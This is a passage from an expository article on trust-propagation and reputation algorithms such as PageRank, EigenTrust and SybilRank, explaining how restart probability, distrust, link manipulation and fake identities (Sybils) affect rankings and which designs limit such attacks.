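The choice of restart probability, a, can change the order of the agents. Suppose five agents trust only W, W trusts only Y, and Y trusts all seven agents equally. With a = 0.15, Y comes first with 34.8% of the total score, against 33.4% for W. With a = 0.25, W leads by 33.2% to 31.9%. They change places at a = 0.2. W has more direct support, while Y depends on trust passed on through W, and second-hand trust counts for less as a rises. Choosing a therefore means deciding how much second-hand trust should count, which the trust matrix doesn't determine.

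Bressan and Peserico (2010), in *Choose the damping, choose the ranking?*, prove that on some networks the top agents appear in every possible order as the restart probability varies, even within an arbitrarily narrow range. The top five, for example, can appear in all 120 orders. These networks are specially constructed, so the result doesn't show that real rankings are this unstable. But Langville and Meyer also warn that slightly different restart probabilities can produce very different PageRanks. They prove that a small change in the restart probability, a, changes a score by at most 1/a times as much, so scores can be more sensitive when a is low.

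A small change to the links can also change the ranking a lot. If some pages change their links and a is 0.15, the differences between the old and new scores add up to no more than 11.3 times the changed pages' combined old score. Changing links on unimportant pages therefore can't change the scores much, but it can still change the ranking if many scores are close together. Langville and Meyer cite an example by Ronny Lempel and Shlomo Moran in which one changed link on a very low-ranking page turns the whole ranking upside down. They also give little weight to an experiment in which PageRank stayed stable after researchers deleted a random 30% of pages, because random deletion mostly removes unimportant pages, whereas on the real web the important pages change most often.

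### Two camps

Without normalisation, group size has a much larger effect. Suppose eleven agents form two camps, one of six and one of five. Each agent gives a trust of 1 to itself and everyone else in its camp, and 0 to the other camp. As in the case of the 98 agents and the two they persecute, the larger camp ends up with the whole score, one sixth for each member. This happens slowly because the camps are close in size. If everyone starts with an equal score, the larger camp's share of the total rises from 55% to 88% after ten rounds and 98% after twenty.

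If one agent now changes sides, and the other agents' opinions of one another stay the same, the five former colleagues fall from one sixth each to zero and the other camp's members rise from zero to one sixth each.

A friendship between the camps softens the result, but the scores remain uneven. If one agent from each of the original camps trusts the other, ordinary members of the larger camp score 14.2% each and ordinary members of the smaller camp 2.3%, although members of both camps have almost the same number of supporters. The gap widens as the camps grow. With camps of 60 and 50 and a single friendship, ordinary members of the larger camp score about 600 times as much as those of the smaller.

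The eigenvector can also concentrate around one popular agent. Suppose a celebrity and each of 100 fans trust each other, but the fans don't trust one another. In a separate group of ten, everyone trusts everyone else. All of these people also trust themselves. The leading eigenvalue is 11 for the celebrity and fans and 10 for the group of ten, so the group of ten scores zero. Each fan therefore outranks everyone in that group, even though only one other person trusts the fan and nine others trust each member of the group.

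Normalising and uniform restarts would solve the problem of the two camps. All eleven agents would score one eleventh, even after one of them changed sides. Eigenmorality can't use this solution, since its scores become meaningless if the rows are normalised. It could use the method of Katz and Hubbell, in which everyone gets a fixed allowance and each link passes on only a fraction of a score, but somebody would again have to choose the fraction. With an allowance of 1 and a fraction of 0.1, each member of the larger camp scores 2.5 and each member of the smaller camp scores 2. With a fraction of 0.16, the scores are 25 and 5.

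### Is my enemy's enemy my friend?

Distrust is harder to pass along a chain than trust. If A distrusts B and B distrusts C, ordinary matrix multiplication turns the two negatives into a positive, so A ends up trusting C. Guha, Kumar and colleagues (2004) point out in *Propagation of Trust and Distrust* that this may be right if B's values are the opposite of A's. But if A thinks B has poor judgment, and B thinks the same of C, A should perhaps distrust C even more.

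A loop that includes distrust can keep the scores from ever settling. Suppose A trusts B, B trusts C, and C distrusts A. Following the loop leads A to distrust itself, and repeated updating reverses the sign of every score every three rounds. More generally, once a matrix has negative entries, its leading eigenvector may not consist of real numbers. Even a real one can leave open which side is good, as eigenmoses shows.

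Guha and colleagues tested several methods on Epinions, a product-review site whose users could mark one another as trusted or distrusted. The data contained 841,372 such statements, 85% of them positive. They hid 3,250 statements, one at a time, and tried to predict each from the rest. The best method let trust travel along chains but distrust only one step, so that a distrusted user's own opinions were discounted. On a sample with equal numbers of positive and negative statements, it was wrong 14.7% of the time. The same method was wrong 18.0% of the time if it ignored distrust, and also if it let distrust travel along chains too. When the methods could infer only from one link to the next, passing distrust along produced more errors than ignoring it (20.6% against 17.5%).

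Borgs, Chayes and colleagues (2016), in *A novel approach to propagating distrust*, propose a small change to the PageRank equation. They imagine someone asking friends, and friends of friends, whether to see a particular doctor. The person asking has a score of 1, and everyone else's score is

tⱼ = max(0, t₁c₁ⱼ + t₂c₂ⱼ + … + tₙcₙⱼ),

where negative entries represent distrust and the absolute values in each row add up to at most 1. EigenTrust sets each negative opinion to zero before adding the opinions up. Borgs and colleagues set only a negative total to zero, so one agent's distrust can cancel another's trust. An agent whose total is negative then has no influence, either through its vote on the doctor or through its opinions of others. My friend's enemy is my enemy, but my enemy's enemy is nobody in particular.

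Ignoring the opinions of distrusted agents avoids a strange feature of ordinary multiplication, under which a long chain of distrust counts for or against the doctor depending on whether the number of links is even or odd. But this rule doesn't always give unique scores. Suppose S gives half its trust to each of U and V, who use their entire rows to distrust each other. Any non-negative scores for U and V that add up to one half satisfy the equation. If U and V instead use 80% of their rows to distrust each other and the rest to trust people who have seen the doctor, each must score about 0.28. Borgs and colleagues prove that the scores of all agents who can affect the recommendation are unique, and that their rule is the only one satisfying six axioms they consider reasonable. They acknowledge that it discards useful information in two-sided disputes, such as party politics, where a distrusted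 person's dislike may count in someone's favour.

*On Manipulating Weight Predictions in Signed Weighted Networks* (Lizurej, Michalak and Dziembowski, 2023) describes the Fairness-Goodness Algorithm, published by Srijan Kumar and colleagues in 2016, which scores agents separately as raters. An agent's goodness is the average of the ratings it receives, which range from −1 to 1, after each is multiplied by the rater's fairness. A rater's fairness is 1 minus half the average gap between its ratings and the goodness of the agents it rated. The two definitions are circular, like those of hubs and authorities, but they have a unique solution, and the possible error halves with each round. Fairness is never negative, so an unfair rater's ratings count for less but are not reversed.

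The method treats disagreement as a sign of unfairness, though, so it penalizes honest dissenters. If nine agents rate someone 1, a tenth rates the same person −1, and none of them rates anyone else, the person's goodness is 0.8. Each of the nine has a fairness of 0.9 and the tenth has 0.1, even if only the tenth saw the person behave badly.

### When scores change behaviour

All these examples hold the trust matrix fixed, but people use scores to decide whom to deal with, and those dealings produce the next matrix. Suppose two equally good peers, X and Y, offer the same files, and the first user happens to choose X. X then has a good record and Y has none, so if everyone picks the top scorer, every later user chooses X and Y never gets a chance to show that it is just as good.

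Kamvar and colleagues simulated 20 honest peers, with no seeds and no attackers. When downloaders always chose the highest-scoring peer that had the file, one peer pulled far ahead and would eventually have handled virtually every request it could answer. A different peer led in each run, so the lead was largely due to early luck. The leader's high score accurately reflected the many good files it had supplied, but it was weak evidence that the other peers were worse.

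EigenTrust largely removed the problem by choosing peers at random, weighted by score. The peer that dominated under the first rule then handled 8% of requests, not far above an equal share of 5%. Kamvar and colleagues measured no loss of protection against bad files.

Scores can also change whom agents choose to trust. In *On the α-Sensitivity of Nash Equilibria in PageRank-Based Network Reputation Games*, Chen, Teng and colleagues study pages that choose their outgoing links to maximise their own PageRank. They prove that, for some patterns of links, whether any page could gain by changing its own links depends on the restart probability.

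## How do fake identities raise a score?

The point of PageRank is to measure what others think of an agent, but an agent can also raise its own score by changing whom it links to. Hopcroft and Sheldon (2008), in *Manipulation-Resistant Reputations Using Hitting Time*, explain why in terms of the random walker and the restart probability a. Call the stretch between two restarts a trip. Let p be the chance that a trip reaches the agent at all, and r the chance that a walker who leaves the agent comes back before the trip ends. A trip that reaches the agent visits it 1/(1 − r) times on average, and trips last 1/a steps on average, so the agent's share of the walker's time is

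score = ap / (1 − r).

The agent's own links can't change p, because a walker follows them only after arriving, but they do affect r. Ignoring self-links, the quickest way back takes two steps. With a = 0.15, the probability that a walker takes two steps without a restart is 0.85² = 0.7225. r reaches this maximum when the agent links only to a partner that links only to it. The agent's score is then 1/(1 − 0.7225), or about 3.6, times what it would be if walkers never came back.

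An agent normally does best with a single link. With several links, r is the average of the chances of returning through each one, which can't exceed the highest of those chances. The best target is one of the agent's supporters, meaning an agent that already links to it, because a walker can return only through a supporter, and linking directly to the right one saves steps.

In the three-agent example from the first section, A split its trust between B and C, B trusted C, and C trusted A. If A drops B and links only to C, A's score rises from 0.388 to 0.464 and B's falls from 0.215 to 0.05, though A's opinion of B may not have changed. B can't regain its score by changing its own links, because nobody links to B any more and walkers that leave it have no link back.

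### What happens if everyone does this

Sheldon (2010), in *Manipulation of PageRank and Collective Hidden Markov Models*, studies which networks are stable, meaning that no page can raise its PageRank by changing only its own links. Many quite complicated networks are stable, but their stability depends on a delicate balance. According to *Game-theoretic aspects of link placement in the WWW*, by Kouroupas and Papakonstantinopoulou, if a network is not stable, some page can gain by replacing all its links with a single link. They also find that every stable network has a core in which all links are mutual.

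Four agents who all link to one another are balanced in this way. By symmetry, each is equally likely to get a walker back from any of the others, so nobody gains or loses by dropping a link. Suppose the first agent drops its links to everyone except the second. The second now gains by linking only to the first. That leaves the third and fourth with no incoming links except each other's, so they gain by linking only to each other. All four end up with the score they started with, 0.25, but eight of the twelve links are gone.

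Sheldon finds that when pages take turns improving their links, the network usually breaks up into pairs, isolated pages and other small groups. The links would then give a search engine very little information about which pages their authors valued.

### Inventing a partner

A two-way link raises an agent's score most when the partner links to nobody else, and an agent can create such a partner by opening a second account. In a 2002 paper, John Douceur called creating multiple identities a Sybil attack. The paper's abstract concludes that such attacks are always possible without a central authority, except under unrealistic assumptions about participants' resources and coordination. Agents on a network see only one another's identities, so they can't tell whether two identities have the same owner. Asking existing identities to vouch for new ones doesn't solve this, because fake identities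 can vouch for one another.

To see how much Sybils can raise a score, suppose PageRank runs with uniform restarts and a = 0.15 on 100 agents, each with at least one outgoing link. One agent, the attacker, has no incoming links, so its score comes only from restarts and equals 0.15/100 = 0.0015.

The attacker now creates 100 Sybils, splits its links equally among them, and has each of them link only to it. There are 200 agents, so each gets 0.15/200 = 0.00075 from restarts. Let X be the attacker's score and Y the Sybils' combined score. Then

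X = 0.00075 + 0.85Y

Y = 0.075 + 0.85X.

Putting the second equation into the first gives X = 0.0645 + 0.7225X, so X = 0.0645/0.2775 = 0.232. The attacker's score has risen 155-fold, although no honest agent links to it. The attacker is also certain to rank first, because even an honest agent that received all the links of the other 98 honest agents, and linked only to them, would score 0.228.

The same calculation with other numbers of Sybils gives:

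| Sybils | Attacker's score | Attacker and Sybils together |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0015 | 0.15% |
| 1 | 0.0099 | 2% |
| 10 | 0.047 | 10% |
| 100 | 0.232 | 50.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.418 | 91% |

A single Sybil raises the attacker from the lowest score to the average. As the number of Sybils grows, the attacker's score approaches 0.46 and the honest agents' combined score approaches zero.

Most of this gain comes from the assumption that every new identity receives an equal share of the restarts, rather than from the links going back and forth. In the example, the attacker's 101 identities collect 50.5% of all restarts, and because they link only to one another, they keep 50.5% of the total score. If the Sybils got no restarts and the original 100 agents kept theirs, the attacker would score 0.0015/0.2775 = 0.0054, the same factor of 3.6 as before, whether it had one Sybil or a hundred.

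If restarts go only to seeds, as in EigenTrust, this attacker scores zero no matter how many Sybils it creates. An attacker whom honest agents do trust can still raise its score, but by at most a factor of 3.6 at this value of a. Traupman shows that such an attacker should have all its honest supporters link to its main identity, since a walker that arrives at a Sybil might restart before reaching the main one.

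Eigenjesus has a different weakness. When agents form two separate groups, the larger group receives the whole score. If 99 agents are always kind to one another and never interact with an outsider, the outsider can reduce all their scores to zero by creating 99 Sybils that are kind to it and to one another. The outsider loses nothing by being kind to its own Sybils, because whatever one identity gives up, another receives.

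### No symmetric score is Sybilproof

Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that no symmetric reputation function is Sybilproof, apart from trivial ones such as giving everyone the same score. A reputation function is a rule that turns a network of trust into scores. It is symmetric if the scores depend only on the shape of the network, so that renaming the agents merely moves the scores to the new names. PageRank with uniform restarts and counting supporters are both symmetric.

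The proof starts with an attacker who ranks below another agent, W. The attacker creates one Sybil for every agent in the network and links the Sybils to one another in the same pattern as the original network, with no links between the original and the copy. The two halves now have the same structure, so a symmetric function must give each Sybil the same score as the agent it copies. The attacker therefore owns a Sybil that ties with W, whom the attacker used to rank below.

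B could do this in the three-agent example, where it ranks last. If B creates copies of all three agents, C and its copy tie for first place at 0.199 each, while B's original identity has 0.107. B has to use the copy of C as its identity to benefit, but this is a minor inconvenience in most online systems.

This attack requires a full map of the network and as many Sybils as there are agents. However, Loiseau's lecture slides, *Network Economics* (2016), give a stronger version of the theorem, in which no symmetric function is safe even if the attacker can add only one identity. The two-way link with a single Sybil already shows this for PageRank. Cheng and Friedman later studied PageRank's weakness in *Manipulability of PageRank under Sybil Strategies* (2006).

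How the theorem applies to EigenTrust is less clear. Traupman counts EigenTrust as symmetric because it uses the same seeds for everyone. Under the definition above it isn't, because swapping a seed with another agent changes the scores. Copying the network also doesn't help an attacker, since no walker can get from the seeds to the copy. But EigenTrust isn't Sybilproof, because an attacker with some honest supporters can raise its own score by exchanging links with a Sybil. So a method has to be asymmetric to be Sybilproof, but asymmetry alone isn't enough.

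### Scoring from one agent's viewpoint

Cheng and Friedman also show that a score can be Sybilproof if one agent calculates it by following chains of trust outward from itself. An attacker can arrange the links among its Sybils however it likes, but every chain that reaches them must include a link from an honest agent to one of the attacker's identities, and the attacker can't create such a link by itself. Whether the score is Sybilproof depends on how it combines the chains.

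Maximum flow is one way to combine trust links into a score. It treats each link as a pipe whose capacity is the amount of trust, and scores an agent by how much could flow to it from the agent doing the scoring. Adding Sybils doesn't widen the pipes that lead from honest agents to the attacker, so none of the attacker's identities can score more than the attacker did alone. Loiseau calls methods with this property value-Sybilproof.

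The attacker may still be able to improve its rank by lowering someone else's score. Suppose H is doing the scoring and trusts the attacker at 3 and W at 2, while the attacker trusts W at 2. The attacker scores 3 and W scores 4, because 2 can flow to W directly from H and 2 through the attacker. If the attacker moves its trust from W to a Sybil, W falls to 2 and the attacker overtakes it. So maximum flow is value-Sybilproof but not rank-Sybilproof.

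Fake identities can't raise an attacker's score or rank under PathRank, which ranks agents by the shortest chain of trust that reaches them. An agent whose shortest chain passes through the attacker already ranks below the attacker, and the attacker can't lengthen any other agent's shortest chain. However, an agent with ten independent supporters may rank no higher than one with a single supporter at the same distance.

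These scores also differ between viewpoints. H may rank the attacker first while someone else ranks it last, so there is no shared public ranking. A community can publish the scores from one chosen agent's viewpoint, but that agent then has the same power as a seed.

### When a Sybil can spend its score

A spammer usually creates fake pages to raise the rank of one particular page, but sometimes the Sybils' own scores are useful to an attacker. In Traupman's simulations of EigenTrust, an attacker could link to a set of Sybils, use them to cheat people, and discard each one once it had a bad record. A seed that did this lost only about 5% of its own score, and its Sybils scored nine times as high on average as an ordinary user's Sybils.

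In *On the Sybil-Proofness of Accounting Mechanisms*, Seuken and Parkes (2011) study this problem in networks where agents do work for one another, such as sharing files or relaying data. An accounting mechanism uses agents' reports to estimate how much more work each agent has done than received. This estimate is the agent's score, and agents work for those with high scores. Receiving work lowers an agent's score, which should stop anyone from receiving work indefinitely without doing enough in return.

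Suppose X has done ten units of work for H, so H somewhat trusts X's reports. X creates a Sybil, S, and reports that S has done ten units of work for X. H now mistakes S for a contributor and does some work for it. X's own score is unaffected, and when S's score runs out, X can create another Sybil and make the same report about it.

Seuken and Parkes prove that an attack like this exists for every accounting mechanism that meets four conditions:

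- Agents with no record of giving or receiving work have no effect on anyone else's score.
- If two agents other than the scorer swap places in the records, they swap scores.
- There is at least one situation in which a single report from a neighbour raises a stranger's score above the default.
- Nobody can raise their own score or lower a rival's by misreporting work.

The proof starts with an honest stranger, K, who actually worked for X. X reports this and K's score rises. Seuken and Parkes assume it rises enough for H to work for K. X then makes the same report about S, who has done nothing. H's records are the same as before except for the name, so by the second condition S gets the same score as K.

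Scoring from a single viewpoint does not help here, because H already scores everyone from its own viewpoint. Seuken and Parkes call the second condition "symmetric", but it only requires H to treat all the *other* agents alike. Cheng and Friedman's symmetry also requires that no agent, including H, have a special position.

A mechanism could require reports from several agents before it raises a stranger's score. X could still attack by having a Sybil do enough work to become one of the reporters, but each attack would then take real work. The rule also discards a lot of information, because if agents meet at random, the chance that K different agents have reported on the same stranger falls exponentially as K increases.

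### When the gains have no limit

Seuken and Parkes call an attack strongly beneficial if it requires no work, or if the work gained per unit of work invested grows without limit as the attacker repeats it. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, found a mistake in the proof, which treats the attack as requiring no work even though X had to do ten units of real work before H would believe its reports. If one counts that work, a single Sybil that obtains a limited amount of work doesn't give X an unlimited return. Seuken and Parkes agreed with the correction.

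X gets an unlimited return only if it keeps gaining as it adds Sybils, and the original conditions don't guarantee that. For instance, a mechanism could make everyone X vouches for share a fixed amount of credit. Stannat and colleagues identify two further conditions, either of which guarantees an unlimited return when added to the original ones.

The first, parallel-report responsiveness, applies when X vouches for many Sybils directly. Under it, vouching for another Sybil never lowers the scores of the existing ones. A hundred Sybils then earn at least a hundred times as much as one, for the same ten units of work. Together with the first two of Seuken and Parkes's conditions, this condition guarantees a strongly beneficial attack, provided each Sybil scores high enough for H to work for it.

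Serial-report responsiveness applies to a chain in which X vouches for one Sybil and each Sybil vouches for the next. It requires each new Sybil to score at least as much as the first one did, without lowering the earlier scores. The theorem for chains holds even if agents aren't interchangeable, but its conclusion is about unlimited scores and doesn't directly cover unlimited work.

Maximum flow satisfies both conditions. If ten units of trust can flow from H to X, then ten can flow to each of a hundred Sybils, because H calculates each score separately. Their scores add up to 1,000. No Sybil scores more than X, so maximum flow is still value-Sybilproof, but that's little comfort to H if each Sybil can ask for ten units of work. (Stannat and colleagues also describe maximum flow as rank-Sybilproof, contrary to Loiseau. Their attackers only add false reports and never withdraw true ones,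 which rules out the attack on W above.)

A random walk from H behaves differently, because a walker can only be in one place at a time. Suppose H trusts only X, X trusts only its Sybils, and the Sybils trust nobody, so the walker returns from them to H. With a = 0.15 and all restarts at H, the Sybils together have 28% of the total score, whether there is one or a hundred.

Stannat and colleagues turn this into a list of conditions that together rule out strongly beneficial attacks, measured in scores:

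- An agent has a positive score only if a chain of reports leads to it from the scorer.
- Any number of Sybils that X vouches for directly score no more in total than one would alone.
- The scores along a chain of Sybils add up to a finite total, however long the chain.
- An agent at the end of several chains scores no more than the sum of what each chain would give it separately.
- Trust passed along a chain is never greater than at its weakest link.

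The proof unfolds any network of links among the Sybils into a tree. However many Sybils one agent vouches for, together they are worth no more than one, so each branching reduces to a single chain, and the total along a chain is finite.

Stannat and colleagues say that random-walk methods commonly have the second and third properties, but admit that these properties have a drawback. A mechanism can't distinguish Sybils from honest people when X vouches for them, so if X introduces ten honest newcomers, they have to share the credit too.

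The guarantee also allows large gains. An attacker that got a thousand units of work for every unit it contributed would have a finite return, so the mechanism would still count as resistant. And a limit on scores doesn't always limit work. PageRank scores can't exceed 1, yet PageRank with restarts at H allows unlimited gains in work. The attacker creates one Sybil and reports huge amounts of work in both directions between the two of them. Any work it really receives from honest agents is tiny by comparison, so it hardly changes the attacker's score. To extend their result from scores to work, Stannat and colleagues have to assume that the mechanism doesn't allow this.

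### What the theorems leave possible

All of these results assume that anyone can create identities freely and that the scorer has only records of who has trusted or worked for whom. They don't apply to a system that charges for identities or checks them. An entry fee also discourages whitewashing, in which a user with a bad reputation leaves and returns under a new name. Friedman, Resnick and Sami (2007), in *Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems*, treat whitewashing as a separate threat from Sybils, since the attacker needs only one identity at a time.

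Systems with free identities can still limit what Sybils gain. Hopcroft and Sheldon point out that Cheng and Friedman's standard is very strict, because a scoring rule fails if any agent on any network can improve its rank at all. A search engine or a market may be able to tolerate an attack that moves someone up a few places, or one that needs millions of Sybils to have much effect. Hopcroft and Sheldon suggest using p, the chance that a trip reaches the agent, as the score. An agent's own links can't change p, and Sybils can raise it only by collecting restarts, so the designer can control the damage by deciding how many restarts new identities receive.

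However, giving newcomers fewer restarts makes it harder for honest newcomers to get noticed, and every other restriction on Sybils also affects some honest agents. In *Graph Ranking and the Cost of Sybil Defense*, Farach-Colton, Farach-Colton and colleagues (2018) therefore model ranking as a game between rankers and spammers, in which the ranker has to weigh resisting spam against distorting the ranking.

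## Which designs limit fake identities, and at what cost?

Restarting only at seeds gives Sybils no initial trust and limits how much they can multiply any trust the attacker has earned honestly.

To find that limit, take a group of identities that one attacker controls, none of them a seed. Let G be the group's total score, and E the score that flows into it from other agents in each round. A share a of all scores returns to the seeds every round, so the group keeps at most 1 − a of its own total. At the fixed point,

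G ≤ E + (1 − a)G, and therefore G ≤ E/a.

A closed group, whose members trust only one another, reaches this limit exactly. With a = 0.15, its total score is 6.7 times the score that flows into it, however many Sybils it contains. A group that no outsider trusts has a score of zero. The same limit applies to EigenTrust's spies. The cheats they vouch for have 5.7 times the spies' score, so the spies and cheats together have 6.7 times the spies' score.

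A higher restart probability makes the limit stricter. With a = 0.4, a closed group has only 2.5 times the score that flows in. But honest trust also travels less far. A walker follows four links without restarting 52% of the time if a is 0.15, but only 13% if a is 0.4, so honest agents far from the seeds lose much of their score.

### Spam resistance and distortion

Farach-Colton and colleagues model an attacker who can create pages for free but must pay to take over an existing page, for example by buying or hacking it. The ranker can make a page more expensive to take over by watching it more closely, but the prices of all pages other than the trusted ones must add up to 1. A ranking's spam resistance is the lowest ratio of an attacker's spending to its share of the total score, when the ranker sets the best possible prices.

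PageRank with uniform restarts has no spam resistance, because an attacker can gain score for free by creating pages. If every restart returns to a single seed page, the spam resistance is at least the restart probability a, provided the ranker prices pages in proportion to their scores. A random walker who reaches a captured page can stay among the attacker's pages until the next restart, which takes 1/a steps on average, so a captured page with score x brings the attacker a score of at most x/a. With a = 0.15, an attacker who wants 10% of the total score must pay at least 1.5% of the combined price of all pages.

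A rule that scores only the trusted pages is impossible to spam, but it's useless as a ranking. Farach-Colton and colleagues therefore also measure distortion. They compare each page's score with the share of time a walker would spend there without restarts, and take the largest factor by which any page's score is too high or too low. (They ignore errors among pages whose scores are negligible either way.)

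A single seed does very badly on this measure. If a million pages all link to one another, each should get a millionth of the total score, but the seed gets at least 0.15, which is 150,000 times its proper share. A designer could disregard the seed's own score, but the seed can also inflate the scores of nearby pages. Uniform restarts can also severely distort scores, because a page that many unimportant pages link to collects all their restarts.

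Farach-Colton and colleagues propose computing a separate ranking from each of k seeds, giving every page the lowest of its k scores, and rescaling the results. Each seed inflates the scores of pages near it, but only in its own ranking, so taking the minimum removes the inflation if the seeds are far enough apart. They say that Google used this version and, as far as they know, never ranked search results with uniform restarts. They prove that the method has low distortion, and a spam resistance of at least a/3k, on networks where a random walk's position soon depends very little on where it started.

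The guarantee is weaker than it sounds. It limits distortion to 1 + 210aT log₂ n, where n is the number of pages and T is roughly the number of steps before a random walk's position stops depending on where it started, and it applies only if this limit is at most 2. For a million pages, a must then be below about 0.00024 even if T is 1. Fifteen randomly chosen seeds are then enough to keep distortion within the limit 99.9% of the time, but the guaranteed spam resistance is only about 0.000005. That doesn't rule out an attacker capturing the entire ranking for the price of five or six average pages. The method may do much better in practice, since proofs like this one often use larger constants than necessary.

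### Maximum flow

A small example shows why maximum flow limits Sybils. Suppose H scores the other agents and trusts P at 5 and Q at 4. P trusts the attacker, X, at 2, and Q trusts X at 1. At most 3 can flow from H to X, so X scores 3. X then creates a thousand Sybils, which all report enormous trust in one another. Every route from H to a Sybil must still use the link from P to X or the link from Q to X. These two links form a cut, because removing them would separate H from X and all its Sybils. No flow can exceed the total capacity of a cut it must cross, so no Sybil can score more than 3.

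The cut limits each Sybil's score but not their combined score. A designer can limit that too by making everyone share the same flow. For example, if each member H admits uses up one unit, only three of X's identities can get in. Advogato, a website for free-software developers, used a version of this idea to certify members, starting from a few seeds. *Sybil-resistant trust mechanisms in distributed systems* (Otte, 2016) also uses maximum flow to limit the profit from Sybil attacks, and tests the method on data from Tribler, an anonymous file-sharing network.

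When nobody manipulates the scores, maximum flow tells good agents from bad ones less well than PageRank does, according to earlier work cited in *Personalized Hitting Time for Informative Trust Mechanisms Despite Sybils* (Liu, Parkes and Seuken, 2016). One likely reason is that a single low-capacity link can limit many agents' scores. If H has given out only one unit of trust, for example, nobody can score more than 1, and many agents will tie.

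### Hitting time

Hopcroft and Sheldon propose a hitting-time score, which is the chance that a walker reaches an agent before the next restart. An agent's links can't change its own score, but they can lower other agents' scores. An attacker can divert only the walkers that reach it first, so it can't reduce anyone's score by more than the attacker's own, and it can't overtake an agent that scores at least twice as much. With a = 0.15, it can catch up with at most 13 agents whose scores are at least 50% higher than its own.

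If Sybils receive a share ρ of all restarts, an attacker whose hitting-time score was s can raise it to at most (1 − ρ)s + ρ. In the earlier example, restarts are uniform, and the attacker is one of 100 agents and has no supporters. One Sybil raises the attacker's score from 0.010 to 0.018, a much smaller gain than under PageRank, where one Sybil multiplies the score by 6.6. However, 100 Sybils still raise the hitting-time score to 0.43.

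Liu and colleagues remove this weakness by starting every walk at the agent who wants to know the scores, so Sybils get no restarts at all. They compare this personalised hitting time with four other rules and work out the best attack on each. In every case the attacker should withdraw its trust from everyone else, or rate them all zero if the rule averages ratings. The rules differ in how Sybils help:

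| Scoring rule | Best use of Sybils |
|---|---|
| PageRank with uniform restarts | As many as possible, each exchanging links with the attacker |
| PageRank from the asker's viewpoint | One, exchanging links with the attacker |
| Hitting time with uniform restarts | As many as possible, each linking to the attacker |
| Hitting time from the asker's viewpoint | None |
| Average of all ratings | As many as possible, each giving the attacker the top rating |

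In simulations with 500 agents, each of whom had dealt with 50 others, an attacker using one fake identity rose about 70 places under PageRank computed from the asker's viewpoint. Attackers hardly moved under personalised hitting time.

Liu and colleagues then tested how well the scores helped honest agents choose partners. Each honest agent chose the highest-scoring partner from a random 5% of a 100-agent network, and the researchers counted how often the deal succeeded. Each attacker had ten Sybils. In networks with few links, personalised hitting time did best once more than 4% of agents were attackers, while PageRank and ordinary hitting time were slightly better with fewer attackers. In networks with many links, personalised hitting time did best once more than 10% were attackers, and a plain average of ratings did best with fewer. The plain average also beat both methods that use uniform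 restarts in a fairly dense network where a fifth of the agents were attackers.

The method takes more computation than PageRank. An exact calculation for all pairs of agents takes time proportional to the fourth power of their number, so Liu and colleagues estimate the scores from simulated walks, which is faster for networks of more than about 100 agents. Personalised scores are also uninformative for an agent until it has links of its own for a walker to follow.

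### MeritRank's decay rules

Liu and colleagues assume that the attacker cares only about its main identity's score. If Sybils can use their own scores, the attacker can gain by linking to one Sybil, which links to a second, and so on. Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse (2022), in *MeritRank*, point out that personalised hitting time is vulnerable to such a chain. A walker who reaches the attacker goes on to the first Sybil with probability 1 − a, to the second with probability (1 − a)², and so on. Together the Sybils can score up to (1 − a)/a times as much as the attacker, or 5.7 times at a = 0.15.

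MeritRank accepts that Sybils will gain something, and aims to keep their combined score below a fixed multiple of what the attacker earned honestly, however many there are. Nasrulin and colleagues test three rules that reduce scores:

- *Transitivity decay* ends a walk with a fixed probability at each step. This is the restart probability under another name. They mostly set it to 0.4, which limits the chain of Sybils to 1.5 times the attacker's score.
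- *Connectivity decay* reduces an agent's score if most of the walks that reach it pass through the same intermediary, as all walks to an attacker's Sybils do.
- *Epoch decay* makes old reputation fade, so that an attacker can't live off trust it earned long ago.

They tested these rules on three years of posts, likes and votes by 2,057 users of the forum of MakerDAO, an online organisation that runs a cryptocurrency. The test was demanding because the attacker was one of the ten users with the highest reputations, and walks also started from those ten, but it covered only one community.

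Transitivity decay and connectivity decay both reduced the attacker's gains, and they worked best together. Connectivity decay changed the scores less for a given level of protection, but it penalises honest newcomers whom only one established member knows. Epoch decay made attacks more profitable because it gives more weight to recent feedback, and the attacker could supply new Sybils every week.

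Nasrulin and colleagues also propose a "trilemma", conjecturing that no decentralised reputation system can resist Sybils, be "trustless" (not dependent on particular trusted parties) and judge any kind of contribution at the same time. An authority can check identities and assess any kind of work, but everyone has to trust it. Cryptographic proofs need no authority, but they work only for contributions that a computer can verify, such as data storage. Members' feedback on one another needs no authority and can cover any kind of contribution, but Sybils can distort it.

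They support the conjecture with these three examples but don't prove it. Their experiment isn't clearly trustless, since it gives a special role to ten established users. But the trilemma does fit the theorems about Sybils, in which a scoring rule gains protection by treating some agent's viewpoint as special.

### SybilRank at Tuenti

Social networks can use these methods to find fake accounts, and Tuenti, then Spain's largest social network, tried this on real accounts. Tuenti had 11 million users and 14 full-time employees who investigated accounts that other users reported, but only about 5% of the accounts they inspected were fake. *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*, by Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues, describes SybilRank, a method for choosing which accounts to inspect first.

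SybilRank gives all the initial trust to seed users whom inspectors have verified. In each round, users split their trust equally among their friends. The calculation has no restarts and stops early, after a number of rounds that grows only with the logarithm of the number of users. SybilRank then divides each user's trust by their number of friends, so that having many friends doesn't in itself raise a score.

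Stopping early matters because trust takes time to spread from real users to fake ones. Suppose 900 real users and 100 fake ones have ten friends each, with only ten friendships between the two groups. All the trust starts with the real users, and for simplicity it stays evenly spread within each group. After ten rounds, the average fake user has about a tenth as much trust as the average real user. After 500 rounds, the two are almost equal, so the ranking no longer separates them.

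EigenTrust's restarts also keep trust away from the fakes, but they concentrate it near the seeds. In one of Cao and colleagues' simulations with 10,000 real users, more than 9,400 had EigenTrust scores too low to distinguish them from fakes. In most simulated attacks, EigenTrust's error rates were at least 20% higher than SybilRank's.

Cao and colleagues ran SybilRank on all of Tuenti's friendships as of August 2011, with seeds in every large community. Inspectors then checked a random sample of 100 accounts from each block of 50,000, starting with the lowest-ranked. Nearly all the accounts in the first block were fake, as were about 90% of the lowest-ranked 200,000. Above that point, the share of fakes fell abruptly to about 50% and then 10%. Cao and colleagues estimated that checking the 200,000 accounts would take 570 hours, while finding the same number of fakes through user reports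 would take 10,300 hours.

This is strong evidence that SybilRank saved work, but it doesn't show what share of all fakes the method found. Cao and colleagues had an estimate but couldn't publish it for confidentiality reasons. The method also can't replace the inspectors, since about 20,000 of the 200,000 accounts didn't warrant suspension. It excluded very recent accounts because genuine newcomers have too few friends to distinguish them from fakes.

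### When fakes make real friends

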